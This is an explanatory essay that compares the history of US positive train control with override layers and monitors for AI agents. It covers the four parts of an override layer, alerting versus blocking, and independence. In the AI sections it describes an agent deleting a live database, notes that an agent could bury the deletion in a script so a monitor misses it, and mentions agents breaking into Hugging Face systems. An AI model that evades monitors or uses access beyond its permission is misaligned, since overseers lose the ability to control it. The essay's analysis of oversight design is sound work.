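# Independent override layers for AI agents and the slow arrival of positive train control

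## What an override layer is, on a railroad and around an AI agent

Positive train control (PTC) is a family of American systems that brake a train when its crew exceeds a speed limit or fails to stop where it must. On October 14, 1970, the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970) recommended a study of automatic train control for places where passenger trains have to meet. On December 29, 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the government's rail safety regulator, announced that PTC was in operation on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it. Those fifty years are relevant to companies that build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. These companies now want a similar device that is separate from the agent and can stop it.

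The Darien collision happened in August 1969 on a single-track commuter branch with no automatic signals. A dispatcher ordered one train to pull into a siding so that another could pass. The engineer (the train's driver) had the written order but ran past the siding. The trains hit head-on at about 30 miles per hour each, killing four people.

It is debatable whether the investigators' response amounted to a call for PTC. The National Transportation Safety Board's *NTSB Closes 3 Key Positive Train Control Safety Recommendations* (2021) dates the agency's campaign back more than 50 years and counts Darien as the first of 154 accidents it investigated that PTC could have prevented. The retired railroad manager David Schanoes argues in *PTC's 50th Anniversary* that the agency asked only for a feasibility study, and only if a pending bill gave the regulator more power. He is right about the wording,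 but the 1970 report also concluded that the branch had no automatic control to keep a train from running past its meeting point. PTC later provided that kind of control.

### The four parts

An override layer is a system separate from the operator that can stop the operator when it is about to break a set limit. It needs a stated limit, a measurement of what the operator is doing, a prediction of when the operator will break the limit, and a means of stopping it. Without a means of stopping the operator, the system is only an alarm. If it can't predict a breach, it will act only after one has happened, which is too late for a loaded train.

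When a train approaches a red signal, the limit is the signal itself, which marks the end of the train's movement authority, its permission to occupy a stretch of track. Equipment on the locomotive measures the train's position and speed, and PTC continuously predicts how far the train would travel if the brakes came on now. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system*, the prediction accounts for the train's speed and weight, the slope and curvature of the track, and the speed restrictions ahead. When the remaining distance gets short, PTC warns the engineer. If the engineer does not respond in time, PTC applies the brakes, and it can escalate to an emergency application if ordinary braking will not be enough. The crew cannot cancel this automatic braking, called enforcement, or release the brakes until the train has come to a full stop.

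In September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth neighborhood of Los Angeles passed a red signal and struck a freight train, killing 25 people. The accident led Congress to act. The GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a review by Congress's audit agency, concluded that PTC could have prevented the collision by alerting the operator to the signal and then stopping the train before it.

Schanoes's main complaint about the 1970 recommendation concerns measurement, which outsiders tend to take for granted. The Darien branch had no track circuits, which use an electric current in the rails to detect trains, so no machine on the line could locate a train. Dispatchers worked from telephone calls and written records. Schanoes argues that a rule for stopping trains automatically was of little use there until somebody installed a way of finding them.

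### An AI agent about to delete a database

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools over many steps. The model itself produces only text, but a surrounding program gives it a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a database connection, and a format for requesting them. When the model outputs a request in that format, known as a tool call, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model produces its next request. A long task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and often no person reads them as they happen.

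Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space on its servers. The agent lists the databases, finds one whose name suggests an old test copy, and issues a tool call to delete it. The name is out of date, and the database holds the company's current customer orders.

An override layer for this case starts from a limit such as "no agent deletes live data without a person's approval". Software between the agent and its tools measures what the agent is doing by receiving every tool call before it runs. It is hard to predict whether a call will break the limit, because the delete command has the same form whether its target is a worthless copy or the live orders. The layer therefore needs its own reliable record of which databases are live. The agent might also write the deletion into a script and then run the script, in which case the final tool call contains little more than a file name.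 To stop a deletion, the layer can decline to pass the call on, pause the agent, or withdraw the passwords and keys that give it access.

PTC has to act while the train is still some distance from the signal, because a train takes a long way to stop. An override layer around an AI agent can stop a tool call right before it runs, and holding the call for a few seconds usually does no harm. Once the call runs, though, the data may be gone in less than a second, and acting late doesn't limit the damage the way late braking reduces the force of a crash.

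### Alerting a person and blocking an action

A monitor is software, sometimes another AI model, that examines an agent's actions or its written reasoning. Some monitors notify a person when they find something suspicious, and that person reviews the case and decides what to do. Others block the action themselves, and any explanation comes afterward.

Some products called "kill switches" automate only detection or only stopping. In Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This automates measurement and prediction but leaves the stopping to people. The software company MuleSoft sells a switch that cuts off an agent's credentials, but a human operator has to notice the trouble and use the switch. OpenAI's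 stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would automate both detection and stopping.

How much this matters depends on how fast the harm happens. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before a group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. That is plenty of time for a person to step in. But the deletion in the example above happens almost at once, so a person who responded to an alert 30 minutes later would be too late to stop it.

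Blocking can cause unneeded stops, which are interventions when no harm would have followed. An unneeded stop halts legitimate work, whereas a mistaken alert takes up only a few minutes of someone's time. A company that sees enough unneeded stops will be tempted to loosen the limit or turn the blocking off. PTC handles the trade-off between alerting and blocking by warning the engineer first and braking only if the warning fails.

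### What PTC has to prevent

An override layer enforces the limits its designers give it and no others. For PTC, Congress wrote them down. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* defines PTC as a system designed to prevent

- collisions between trains;
- derailments caused by excessive speed;
- entry into an established work zone, where track crews may be on the rails;
- movement through a switch left in the wrong position (a switch is the movable section of rail that sends a train onto one track or another).

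The Code of Federal Regulations' *Positive Train Control Systems* (2014) turned those phrases into engineering requirements. It requires a PTC system to "reliably and functionally prevent" all four, but the detailed rules are narrower than that wording suggests. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, where trains must already run at restricted speed, a PTC system satisfies the collision requirement by enforcing the upper limit of that speed, 15 or 20 miles per hour. Restricted speed is slow enough for the train to stop within half the distance the crew can see, so the crew is expected to watch for obstacles and stop in time. Two trains can still collide at that speed even though PTC has met the legal requirement. At a wrongly set switch, PTC generally has to hold the train to restricted speed where signals govern the movement, but on a main line without such signals it has to stop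 the train before the switch.

Many railroad deaths fall outside the list. *Positive Train Control Key Facts*, from the industry's trade body, the Association of American Railroads, notes that PTC does not prevent accidents caused by broken track or equipment, cars on road crossings, or trespassing. GAO pointed out that trespassing is the leading cause of rail-related deaths in the United States.

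In PTC, a computer on the locomotive compares the train's position and speed with the limits ahead and applies the brakes when needed. Trackside units report what the signals show and which way the switches are set. Radios carry messages between the locomotive, the trackside units and the railroad's offices. The back office, a set of servers, sends track data, speed limits and movement authorities to locomotives, drawing on the railroad's existing dispatching and crew systems. GAO counted more than 20 major components in all, many of them first-generation products that suppliers had to develop for PTC.

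### Independent of whom, and in what

Engineers call a safety layer independent in at least four senses, and a layer can be independent in one sense but not the others. It may run on separate hardware, so that a fault in the operator's equipment does not disable it. It may use separate data, so that one false reading does not mislead both the operator and the layer. A separate developer may have built it, which makes it less likely that both designs share the same misunderstanding. And the operator may have no way to switch it off. Similarly, an AI agent's monitor could run on another machine, check the database directly instead of relying on the agent's description of it, come from a different company, and be impossible to switch off without permissions that the agent lacks.

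PTC's separation from the engineer is mostly in hardware. Its onboard computer, radio and positioning equipment do not depend on the engineer's eyesight or attention, which failed at Chatsworth. But PTC has to brake through the same system the crew uses. A crew member cannot cancel a PTC brake application once it has begun, but in 2021 could still have prevented one on some locomotives. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2021-01* (2021) warned that a crew member could defeat enforcement by manually closing a valve in the brake controls before PTC began to brake. The agency asked railroads to audit their locomotives for the flaw and reminded crews that using it could bring a fine or disqualification.

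The Code of Federal Regulations also generally lets a train continue without PTC, at a reduced maximum speed, when the system fails or a crew disables it partway through a trip. On a line with block signals, which divide the track into sections and control entry to each, the limit is 59 miles per hour for a passenger train and 49 for most freight trains. Otherwise, a broken radio or computer would strand a train on the main line. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) proposed new rules for such outages because the agency had found the existing ones inadequate.

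PTC was developed separately from train crews but not entirely separately from the railroads that employ them. Outside suppliers developed most of the components, but the railroads chose the products and fitted them into their own systems. Each host railroad, the company that controls the track, also writes the safety plan that the regulator must approve. The Code of Federal Regulations provides for an independent assessment only where the regulator finds one necessary. It excludes any assessor that the supplier owns or that helped develop the system, but the railroad may pay for the assessment.

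PTC mostly lacks separate data, by design. Federal rules require it to incorporate the indications of the existing signals. PTC measures the train's position and speed itself, but it gets the limits from the same railroad that gives them to the crew. If a fault turns a signal green in front of an occupied track, the engineer sees green and PTC receives the same false permission. If a dispatcher never enters a temporary speed limit, PTC has nothing to enforce. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each safety plan to identify the risks from errors in dispatching instructions, track surveys and the business records that feed the braking calculation. It also contains a warning to designers about common mode failure, in which two elements meant to compensate for each other fail in the same way, particularly when one element monitors another.

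PTC is therefore much more independent of the crew than of the railroad. This arrangement is called an overlay, an override layer added on top of existing signals and rules, which stay in force. Regulators made an overlay easier to justify than a replacement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an overlay that does not meet the strictest design principles can still qualify if, among other things, it removes at least 80 percent of the risk from the accidents PTC is meant to prevent. A stand-alone system that replaces the signals must be shown, "with a high degree of confidence", to introduce no unmitigated new hazards. With an overlay, the old signals are still there when the new equipment fails, but any errors in those signals also pass to the new equipment.

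## Train-stop orders and trials before 2008, and what they cost

Congress first asked about automatic train control in 1906, 64 years before investigators reported on the Darien collision. It directed the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which then regulated the railroads, to study block signals and devices that could control a train automatically. The ICC (1907) counted about 48,700 miles of railroad with block signals, of which only about 6,800 had automatic ones. On the rest, station staff worked the signals by hand and passed word of each train down the line. Automatic signals cost $1,500 to $3,000 per mile of double track, and for years only railroads with heavy, profitable traffic bought them. The commission remarked that some managers had waited for statistics to justify the expense, and had found them only after a collision killed and injured many passengers.

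Even a reliable signal works only if the engineer sees and obeys it. Between January 1911 and March 1922, the ICC investigated 80 collisions caused, directly or indirectly, by engineers missing or disregarding automatic signals. The collisions killed 416 people, according to *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924).

### The 1922 order

A 1920 law let the ICC require devices that would brake a train in such cases. In June 1922 it ordered 49 large railroads to install them on about 5,000 miles of line, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). Each railroad had until January 1, 1925, to equip one division of its main line, typically about 100 miles, and all the locomotives that hauled trains over it. A second order in January 1924 required 47 of these railroads to equip another division and added 45 others. *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads*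 reprinted the second order with its specifications.

The specifications allowed both automatic train stops, which braked a train to a standstill, and speed control, which only slowed it to a set speed. Either kind of device had to keep working, as far as possible, if a part broke or the power failed, which in practice meant that a fault was supposed to stop the train.

Manufacturers offered three ways of getting the signal's message onto a moving locomotive. The costs are the railroads' own estimates from 1924.

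| Device | How the message reached the locomotive | Cost per locomotive | Cost per mile of single track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Part of the locomotive touched a ramp beside the track | $1,020–$1,360 | $1,120–$1,180 |
| Intermittent inductive | A magnet at the track acted on the locomotive without touching it | $1,300–$2,500 | $1,080–$1,705 |
| Continuous inductive | The locomotive picked up an electric current from the rails | $2,400–$3,400 | $1,160–$4,500 |

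The ramp was the oldest and best proven device. The Chicago & Eastern Illinois had used one on a full division since 1914. *Rock Island Installs Train Control* describes another on 165 miles of double track west of Chicago, which cost about $236,000 including the equipment on 102 locomotives. Most railroads still disliked ramps, because the contact was violent at high speed and anything hanging from a train could hit the ramp. With a ramp or a magnet, the locomotive received messages only at certain points, so if a signal cleared just after a train passed a point, the engineer did not find out until the next one. The continuous device reported the change at once, which mattered on crowded lines.

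The continuous device was also the most expensive and the least finished. On the Pennsylvania Railroad's 54-mile trial, engineers recorded 368 failures in nine months. Very few were "false clears", the dangerous kind in which the equipment shows a clear track when it is not. Commissioner John Esch complained that railroads were rejecting a cheap device that the ICC had already approved and choosing complicated ones suited only to their busiest lines. He suspected they were stalling. Commissioner Frank McManamy replied that a device which reduced the number of trains a busy line could carry was a serious problem too.

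### Letting the engineer cancel the stop

The commissioners also disagreed about how much control to leave with the engineer. The 1922 order did not let an engineer prevent a train stop from braking, because the commission wanted a device that did not depend on the engineer's judgment. Railroads and employee representatives objected that automatic braking could be dangerous for a long freight train, especially on a steep grade. It could also leave a train standing in a tunnel or on a bridge.

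In July 1924 the ICC relented and allowed an alert engineer to "forestall" the braking by acknowledging the signal, and then proceed under the operating rules. Esch dissented, arguing that engineers often ran past stop signals on their own judgment and that the change would let them keep doing so. McManamy answered that the ICC had not traced any collision to the forestalling feature in its investigations, and that the device would still stop a train whose engineer had not noticed the signal.

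McManamy's evidence came from only a few installations, but the distinction was sound, because a forestalling device protects much less against a bad decision than against inattention. The ICC soon added limits. According to *Train Control Progress*, it expected engineers to acknowledge each stop signal separately and ruled that they could not interrupt braking once it had begun. To keep engineers from holding the acknowledging button down permanently, manufacturers made it work only during the last 7 to 20 seconds before the braking point.

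### Why the ICC stopped ordering it

The July 1924 decision also suspended the second order for 42 of the railroads that order had newly named. In 1928 the ICC held hearings on whether to require more, and most of the 168 railroads involved asked it not to. Railway Signaling's *Signal and Train Control Hearing Ends* (1928) summarized their testimony, in which the best argument was that the same money would save more lives elsewhere. The Louisville & Nashville calculated that it could put block signals on 1.55 miles of line for the price of one mile of train stop. The St. Louis-San Francisco had spent $243,658 on train control, plus about $22,440 a year on upkeep, and its vice-president saw almost no benefit. Train accidents had killed 10 passengers nationwide in 1927, while 2,371 people had died at road crossings.

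McManamy had found some support for this view in 1924. Of 172 collisions that the ICC investigated from 1921 through 1923, 103 happened on lines without block signals, and only 34 resulted from a failure to observe signals, where a train stop would have helped most. About half of the route that passenger trains used had no block signals.

By the railroads' own figures, train control installed under ICC orders accounted for $22.4 million, or 7 percent, of the about $324 million they had spent on safety equipment since 1920. That small share makes it harder to accept, for the industry as a whole, their claim that the orders were diverting money from better projects. The effect on a single company could be larger. Union Pacific testified that train control had delayed its signal program.

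The Reading Railroad said its locomotives moved around so much that extending train control to more track would mean equipping a large share of the fleet. It also wanted more experience first, to learn whether one company's device would work on another's track. That November the ICC decided to order no more train control for the time being. According to *The Year 1928 in Retrospect and the Outlook for 1929*, the commission expected the railroads to work on standard devices for track that several companies shared.

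Some railroads later took equipment out. The Norfolk & Western installed train control between Roanoke, Virginia, and Hagerstown, Maryland, in 1925 and 1926. In 1933 it removed the automatic braking and kept only the cab signals, which display the trackside signal inside the locomotive. Railway Age's *Automatic train control* (1956) reported that the ICC had let it discontinue those too. By then the railroad had installed centralized traffic control on the line.

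The devices that remained did not always work. A rear-end collision near Council Bluffs, Iowa, injured eleven people. The Interstate Commerce Commission (1943) blamed a train-control system that failed to work as intended, along with the railroad's failure to enforce its operating rules and its employees' failure to obey them.

### The 80 mph rule

By 1947, train stop or train control covered about 14,100 miles of track. That was more than the first order had required, but only about 6 percent of the track that carried passenger trains. In June 1947 the ICC issued a new order based on speed. According to *Signaling Order Issued by ICC*, it required block signals wherever passenger trains ran at 60 mph or more, or freight trains at 50 mph or more. Where any train ran at 80 mph or more, the railroad also had to install an automatic train stop, train control or continuous cab signals by the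 end of 1952.

A railroad could therefore comply with cab signals alone, which inform the engineer and do not necessarily brake the train.

According to a familiar account, railroads avoided the rule by running their trains at 79 mph. The ICC certainly allowed this, stating in its report that any railroad could make the order inapplicable by reducing its speeds. Judging from his concurring opinion, Commissioner Richard Mitchell thought it fair to let a company choose between buying the latest equipment and slowing down.

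> **Where the 80 mph rule applied in 1947**
>
> Track carrying passenger trains: about 227,900 miles
>
> Track where they ran at 80 mph or more: about 33,000 miles
>
> Fast track that already had train stop, train control or cab signals: about 6,600 miles

The railroads' plans were more mixed, according to *I.C.C. Holds Signal Hearing*, a report on hearings that began in September 1947. At least 28 railroads had petitioned for relief, and the ICC heard six of them that week. The Burlington had decided to install cab signals from Chicago to St. Paul and to Omaha. Union Pacific planned them on 993 miles between Omaha and Ogden, Utah. The Santa Fe intended to install train stops on the sections between Chicago and Los Angeles where its streamlined trains exceeded 80 mph, but to equip only the locomotives that pulled those trains.

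On other routes, the railroads asked to keep running trains at high speed without the equipment. The Burlington wanted an exemption for 440 miles between Lincoln and Denver. Union Pacific wanted one for about 1,350 miles, mostly in the mountains and deserts of the West, where a single streamlined train ran each way daily.

When the Santa Fe held its *El Capitan* to 79 mph on one trip from Chicago to Los Angeles, the train arrived 2 hours and 17 minutes late. Commissioner William Patterson thought the railroads were exaggerating the delays and suggested that trains could leave earlier. The Santa Fe estimated that equipping the 6,188 miles of track where it ran trains faster than 79 mph would cost $8.2 million for train stops, $26.8 million for cab signals or $32.1 million for full train control.

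The 79 mph story is right about the incentive but oversimplifies how railroads responded. Several large railroads planned to equip their most important routes but sought to avoid doing so on lines with few fast trains. Because the hearings took place before the installation deadlines, they show what companies intended, not how many miles of track they eventually ran at lower speeds.

The larger weakness was the 80 mph threshold. Trains reached that speed on only about one-seventh of passenger track, and the rule required no automatic protection on the rest, even where many trains met on a single line. A Southern Pacific manager, arguing against the order, testified that the value of a train stop had little to do with speed. Patterson replied that perhaps the ICC should have chosen 60. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which took over rail safety from the ICC, reviewed the threshold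 in the early 1980s and found no compelling reason to raise or lower it.

### Radio-based trials from 1983

The older devices sent a few fixed messages from the track to the locomotive. In 1983 the industry began developing systems that used radio to locate trains and exchange data with them. The Association of American Railroads sponsored one, Advanced Train Control Systems (ATCS), and Burlington Northern developed its own, the Advanced Railroad Electronics System (ARES).

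The Congressional Research Service judged that both systems worked technically, but only on lines that already had full signals. About 40 percent of the North American network had no signals, and train crews there relied on instructions from dispatchers. A railroad adopting either system would have had to add signals to those lines first or leave them out. The review reports that neither seemed economically viable on a national scale.

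The FRA reached a similar conclusion about ATCS in a 1994 report to Congress. It expected the technology to save fuel and make better use of track, but did not think preventing accidents could justify installing it on every line. According to the report, railroads accepted that they would eventually move toward PTC, but with few exceptions they did not yet consider the investment justified.

The next trial, the North American Joint PTC program, began in 1998 with the FRA, the state of Illinois, Union Pacific, Amtrak and the Association of American Railroads as partners. They chose 120 miles of track between Springfield, Illinois, and St. Louis that carried both freight and passenger trains. In June 2005, the FRA kept the project going with another $6.4 million for field tests, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail research foundation obtains FRA grant to continue PTC system tests*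 (2005). Seven years into the program, engineers were still checking whether data passed correctly between the locomotive, the trackside equipment and the dispatch center.

The Illinois program attempted a more ambitious design than most railroads later installed. It used two-way data links and computer-aided dispatching so that a central office could track and direct every train. As late as 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, the freight railroads still judged such a system not worth the additional cost.

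Some railroads went ahead on particular lines. Amtrak adopted automatic train control on its own track between Washington and Boston in 1991, and later added transponders, small devices on the track that send data to a passing train, to enforce speed limits and stops. In 1999 CSX, one of the largest freight railroads, began developing a system that located trains by satellite and was particularly useful on lines without signals. These projects show that technology alone did not hold PTC back. A railroad could have reason to protect a fast passenger route or a remote single-track line, but not to equip thousands of locomotives and every main line.

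### What the FRA's studies counted

For the 1994 report, the Association of American Railroads estimated that radio-based PTC would cost the largest railroads in the United States and Canada up to $1.5 billion. Two years later, the head of the FRA told Congress that the cost of computers and communication equipment was falling. But *An Examination of the Costs and Business Benefits of Positive Train Control* (1997), which the engineering firm Parsons Brinckerhoff prepared for the FRA, implied a cost of $2.5 billion to $3 billion for the same railroads.

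The firm studied five corridors, including Syracuse to Buffalo and Barstow to Los Angeles, and left safety out so that it could measure the business case separately. It estimated savings from

- closer tracking of the work that crews did along the way;
- remote diagnosis of locomotive faults;
- lower fuel use;
- better use of locomotives and cars;
- more reliable service, which might attract customers.

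Benefits other than safety covered between 40 and 90 percent of the cost of buying and running PTC, depending on the corridor and how many locomotives needed equipment. Safety benefits would have had to cover the remaining 10 to 60 percent.

The corridors were not a representative sample, because two major railroads declined to provide data and the firm used the routes for which it could get figures. The FRA thought the results were conservative, partly because the corridors were short. Locomotives travel far beyond any one corridor, so a railroad has to equip many of them to protect a few miles of track. As it adds track, it needs fewer additional locomotives for each mile. The Reading had the same problem in 1928. A railroad therefore had to make a very large commitment at the start to get better value than a small installation offered.

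In 2004 the FRA sent Congress another analysis, which found that the costs still exceeded the direct safety benefits. The agency said it expected PTC to become more affordable.

By 2009 the estimates were much higher. Congress had made PTC compulsory after the Chatsworth collision, and the FRA had to estimate the cost of equipping every line the law covered. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency estimated more than $10 billion in capital costs and $850 million a year in maintenance, compared with $90 million a year in safety benefits. Those benefits included avoiding deaths and injuries, damage to trains and track, cleanup, evacuations and delays.

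Over 20 years, with no discounting, the calculation is

- **Cost:** $10 billion + (20 × $850 million) = $27 billion
- **Safety benefit:** 20 × $90 million = $1.8 billion
- **Ratio:** $15 of cost for every $1 of benefit

Economists usually discount future sums, because money in hand today can earn a return. At 7 percent a year, $1 received every year for 20 years is worth about $10.59 now. The same figures then become

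- **Cost:** $10 billion + (10.59 × $850 million) = about $19 billion
- **Safety benefit:** 10.59 × $90 million = about $0.95 billion
- **Ratio:** about $20 of cost for every $1 of benefit

Discounting makes PTC look worse because the railroads pay the capital cost at the beginning, while the benefits arrive over two decades. This rough calculation assumes that the railroads buy all the equipment on the first day and that it works fully from then on. The FRA's published analysis for its 2010 rule also found a ratio of costs to benefits of about 20 to 1.

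Maintenance alone cost more than nine times the yearly safety benefit, so on these figures PTC would have failed the cost-benefit test even if the hardware had been free.

An average of past accidents may miss rare disasters. The FRA had earlier estimated that PTC could have prevented an average of 7 deaths and 22 injuries a year between 1987 and 1997, and Chatsworth alone killed 25 people. This is a fair objection to the $90 million figure, but the safety benefit would have had to be about 20 times as large to equal the discounted cost. Counting a few more accidents on the scale of Chatsworth would not obviously raise it that much.

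### The dispute over business benefits

The better reply from supporters of PTC was that safety was only part of the return. A central office that knew where every train was could run trains closer together and fit more traffic on the same track. It could also save fuel by slowing a train that would otherwise reach a passing siding too early and have to wait. In 1994 the FRA compared the change to the switch from steam to diesel locomotives, which had paid off far better than anyone predicted.

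In 2009 the agency projected business benefits of $4 billion a year by a decade after full installation. If real, they would far exceed the $90 million for safety. But suppose the railroads received nothing until year 11 and then $4 billion in each of the next ten years. Without discounting, that is $40 billion, easily enough to cover the cost. Discounted at 7 percent, it is worth about $14 billion at the start, less than the gap of about $18 billion between the cost and the safety benefit. PTC would pay for itself within 20 years only if a good part of the savings came earlier.

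The railroads doubted that anyone could estimate such savings for the whole industry. They told the FRA in 1994 that their routes, customers and finances varied too widely for an average to mean much. They also objected to counting better crew schedules as a benefit, because schedules depended on union negotiations. The FRA disagreed, but Parsons Brinckerhoff left crew scheduling out.

Another problem with crediting all of these savings to PTC was that railroads could buy some of the functions separately, and a few already had. Locomotive diagnostics and electronic work orders need a data link, but not a system that can stop a train. A railroad could buy diagnostics to detect failing engines without waiting for train control, and once it had, those savings could no longer be counted as a benefit of PTC.

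The larger savings in capacity depended on a kind of train control that the railroads mostly did not install. In the overlay design, the Congressional Research Service explains, the existing signals still set the distance between trains, so an overlay cannot safely let them follow each other more closely. The central office also learns where a train is only when the train passes certain equipment along the track, so it lacks the continuous position data it would need to replan traffic minute by minute.

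The review therefore expected little or no business benefit from the overlay. The one possible exception it mentioned was that PTC might have strengthened the railroads' case for cutting freight crews from two people to one, but the FRA had proposed a rule requiring two.

Both sides could therefore be right, because the FRA's $4 billion figure depended on a more capable system, while the railroads were buying a cheaper one that met the law. Choosing the overlay saved money and time at installation but gave up most of the income that might have paid for PTC.

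### What the railroads ended up paying

By 2018 the FRA expected full installation of PTC to cost about $14 billion, more than the 2009 estimate. That was nearly as much as American railroads had been investing each year in everything from track to locomotives, around $15 billion, although they spread the cost of PTC over many years.

| Railroad | Estimated total cost of PTC | Spent by the end of 2016 |
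|---|---|---|
| CSX | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Union Pacific | $2.9 billion | $2.3 billion |

The largest freight railroads paid for most of their own equipment, and some of their customers expected higher freight rates as a result. The Chlorine Institute, a trade group, predicted especially steep increases for toxic chemicals, because their transport was one of the reasons for the law. Commuter railroads generally relied on state and local governments for funding. The federal government provided about $2 billion in loans and grants, mostly for commuter lines, including a $967 million loan to two railroads serving the New York suburbs.

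For small freight railroads, the hardest cost to meet was equipping locomotives. Onboard equipment cost about $55,000, which is less than 3 percent of the price of a new $2 million locomotive but 73 percent of the value of the $75,000 used locomotives that some short lines run. A short line may need the equipment only because its trains travel a few miles over a larger company's track to exchange cars.

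The Congressional Research Service warned that such costs could keep small or new companies off the larger railroads' lines, though it knew of no formal complaint of this. The FRA eased the burden by exempting some small-railroad trains that traveled less than 20 miles on track requiring PTC, and by giving small railroads until 2020 to equip the locomotives that still needed PTC.

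## The 2008 mandate and its missed deadlines

Railroads paid for PTC because Congress ordered them to. Before that, much of the pressure came from accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), who can make recommendations but not issue rules.

The NTSB's requests became firmer after its 1970 call for a feasibility study. In 1990 it put automatic train control on its first Most Wanted list, a public list of the safety improvements it considers most important. According to the Congressional Research Service, it asked the FRA in 1997 to require a system for keeping trains apart on all track where passenger railroads operated. This request followed the NTSB's investigation of a collision between a commuter train and an Amtrak train in Silver Spring, Maryland, that killed eight commuter passengers.

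The FRA replied in 1998 that signal-based equipment was expensive, and that a passenger railroad running on a freight company's track would gain little safety unless the freight company invested too. It also worried that the expense would force passenger railroads to cut service, pushing riders into more dangerous forms of travel. These concerns were reasonable, but the FRA's position left the timing largely to freight companies, most of which did not think PTC was worth the money. In September 2008, the NTSB's *Most Wanted Transportation Safety Improvements* still rated the FRA's response as acceptable but "progressing slowly".

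### Graniteville and Chatsworth

In 2005 a hand-operated switch left in the wrong position sent a freight train carrying chlorine onto a side track in Graniteville, South Carolina, where it hit a parked train. Chlorine escaped from one derailed car and killed nine people, and 5,400 people within a mile had to leave for two weeks. The line had no signals to warn the crew about the switch. The accident was one reason members of Congress introduced a bill in 2007 that would have required PTC in some circumstances.

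The Chatsworth collision of September 12, 2008, killed 25 people and injured more than 100. The NTSB concluded that the commuter train's engineer missed the red signal while sending text messages, and that the lack of PTC contributed to the accident. The line also lacked cab signals and automatic train stops. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reported reason was the cost of equipping the freight locomotives that also used the line.

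President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on October 16, 34 days after the Chatsworth collision. The 2007 bill already contained a version of the requirement, but the collision sped up its passage.

### What the law required

The law applied to the largest freight railroads and to every railroad running regular intercity or commuter passenger trains. They had until December 31, 2015, to put PTC into operation on

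- main lines with regular passenger service;
- main lines that carried at least 5 million gross tons of freight a year and any chemicals that are poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine.

Each railroad had to submit an implementation plan by April 2010, and the FRA had 90 days to approve or reject it. The law listed the accidents PTC had to prevent and required each company's locomotives to work with PTC on other companies' track, but it did not specify a design.

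This freedom let Amtrak extend a system it already used between Washington and Boston. The seven largest freight railroads chose a newer one, the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System (I-ETMS), and most commuter railroads had to use whatever the owner of their track installed. Congress had set a deadline for technology that was not finished. The FRA reported in 2012 that nobody had designed or tested the components that existed before the law to work together in this way.

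The law originally covered about 70,000 miles of track. The FRA's 2010 rule used 2008 traffic to decide which lines needed PTC. If a line later lost its passengers or toxic chemicals, the railroad could ask to exclude it, but the line had to pass two further tests. The Association of American Railroads sued over those tests. As GAO explains, the FRA settled in 2011 and dropped the tests in 2012. After that, a line needed PTC only if it would still carry passengers or the chemicals at the end of 2015, so a railroad could avoid equipping a freight line by rerouting the chemicals.

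The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that such a change would remove about 10,000 miles. The exact reduction is uncertain because published totals vary. GAO reported more than 68,000 miles in 2015, while the FRA's final count was 57,536 route miles. Rerouting did not necessarily put the chemicals at greater risk, because they moved to lines that would have PTC. But trains still using the old lines could collide, and their crews lost the protection the original rule would have given them.

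### Progress toward the deadline

GAO checked on the railroads repeatedly.

| Date | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| August 2013 | Of the four largest freight railroads, only BNSF expected to finish by the end of 2015. Four of seven commuter railroads expected to miss the deadline. |
| September 2015 | Of 29 railroads, 5 expected to have PTC working on their own track by the deadline. Another 20 expected to be one to five years late, 3 had no completion date, and 1 had an exemption. |
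| March 2019 | Of 42 railroads, 4 had finished. |

In 2013 BNSF credited its progress to its long experience with PTC before the law and to building and testing the system in stages. By 2015 none of the four largest freight railroads, BNSF among them, expected to meet the deadline. Metrolink, the commuter railroad in the Chatsworth collision, was one of the five railroads that expected to meet it.

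By the end of 2012, more than four years after the law, railroads had fully equipped less than 1 percent of the locomotives that needed PTC and installed about a third of the 38,000 trackside units. The locomotive figure understates their progress, because they could not finish a locomotive until its software was ready. Some installed the hardware first and planned to take each locomotive out of service again later to finish it. By the end of 2014, freight railroads had fully or partly equipped 13,110 locomotives and had 9,936 left to do.

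Railroads most often blamed suppliers and software. In 2015, according to GAO, only two companies were developing the back-office servers, two made the onboard computers, and three made the trackside equipment. In 2013, most large freight railroads expected a final version of the I-ETMS server in 2014, but suppliers were still testing it in 2015.

Smaller companies had particular trouble getting help from the few specialists. One small company could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large freight railroad intervened. A commuter railroad said some of its costs for PTC equipment and expertise had tripled.

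Testing also exposed many faults. One small railroad reported thousands of defects in its system. In the year before GAO's 2015 report, laboratory tests found two safety-critical defects in the onboard software, which led railroads to suspend trial operations. In 2019, GAO surveyed the 37 railroads that had not finished. Of these, 31 called software a major or moderate problem, and 26 blamed suppliers or contractors. More than half also had trouble getting their systems to work with other railroads' systems.

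The FRA was short of staff as well. Before a railroad could put PTC into regular service, the agency had to approve a safety plan that could exceed 5,000 pages. The agency had 11 people working on PTC in 2013 and 13 in 2015. Its first review took about seven months. By February 2019 reviews averaged 331 days, although the agency's own rules allowed 180, and another 23 plans were due within a year. The agency hired contractors to help with reviews and worked with the industry on a shorter standard format.

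Another delay came from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio. In 2013 it learned that freight railroads had put up about 10,000 radio poles without the required review of their effects on the environment and on historic and tribal sites. It asked them to stop building. The railroads said they lost at least a year while the two sides worked out a faster review process. The FRA told GAO that it had not foreseen the problem, but the railroads had also failed to follow an existing requirement.

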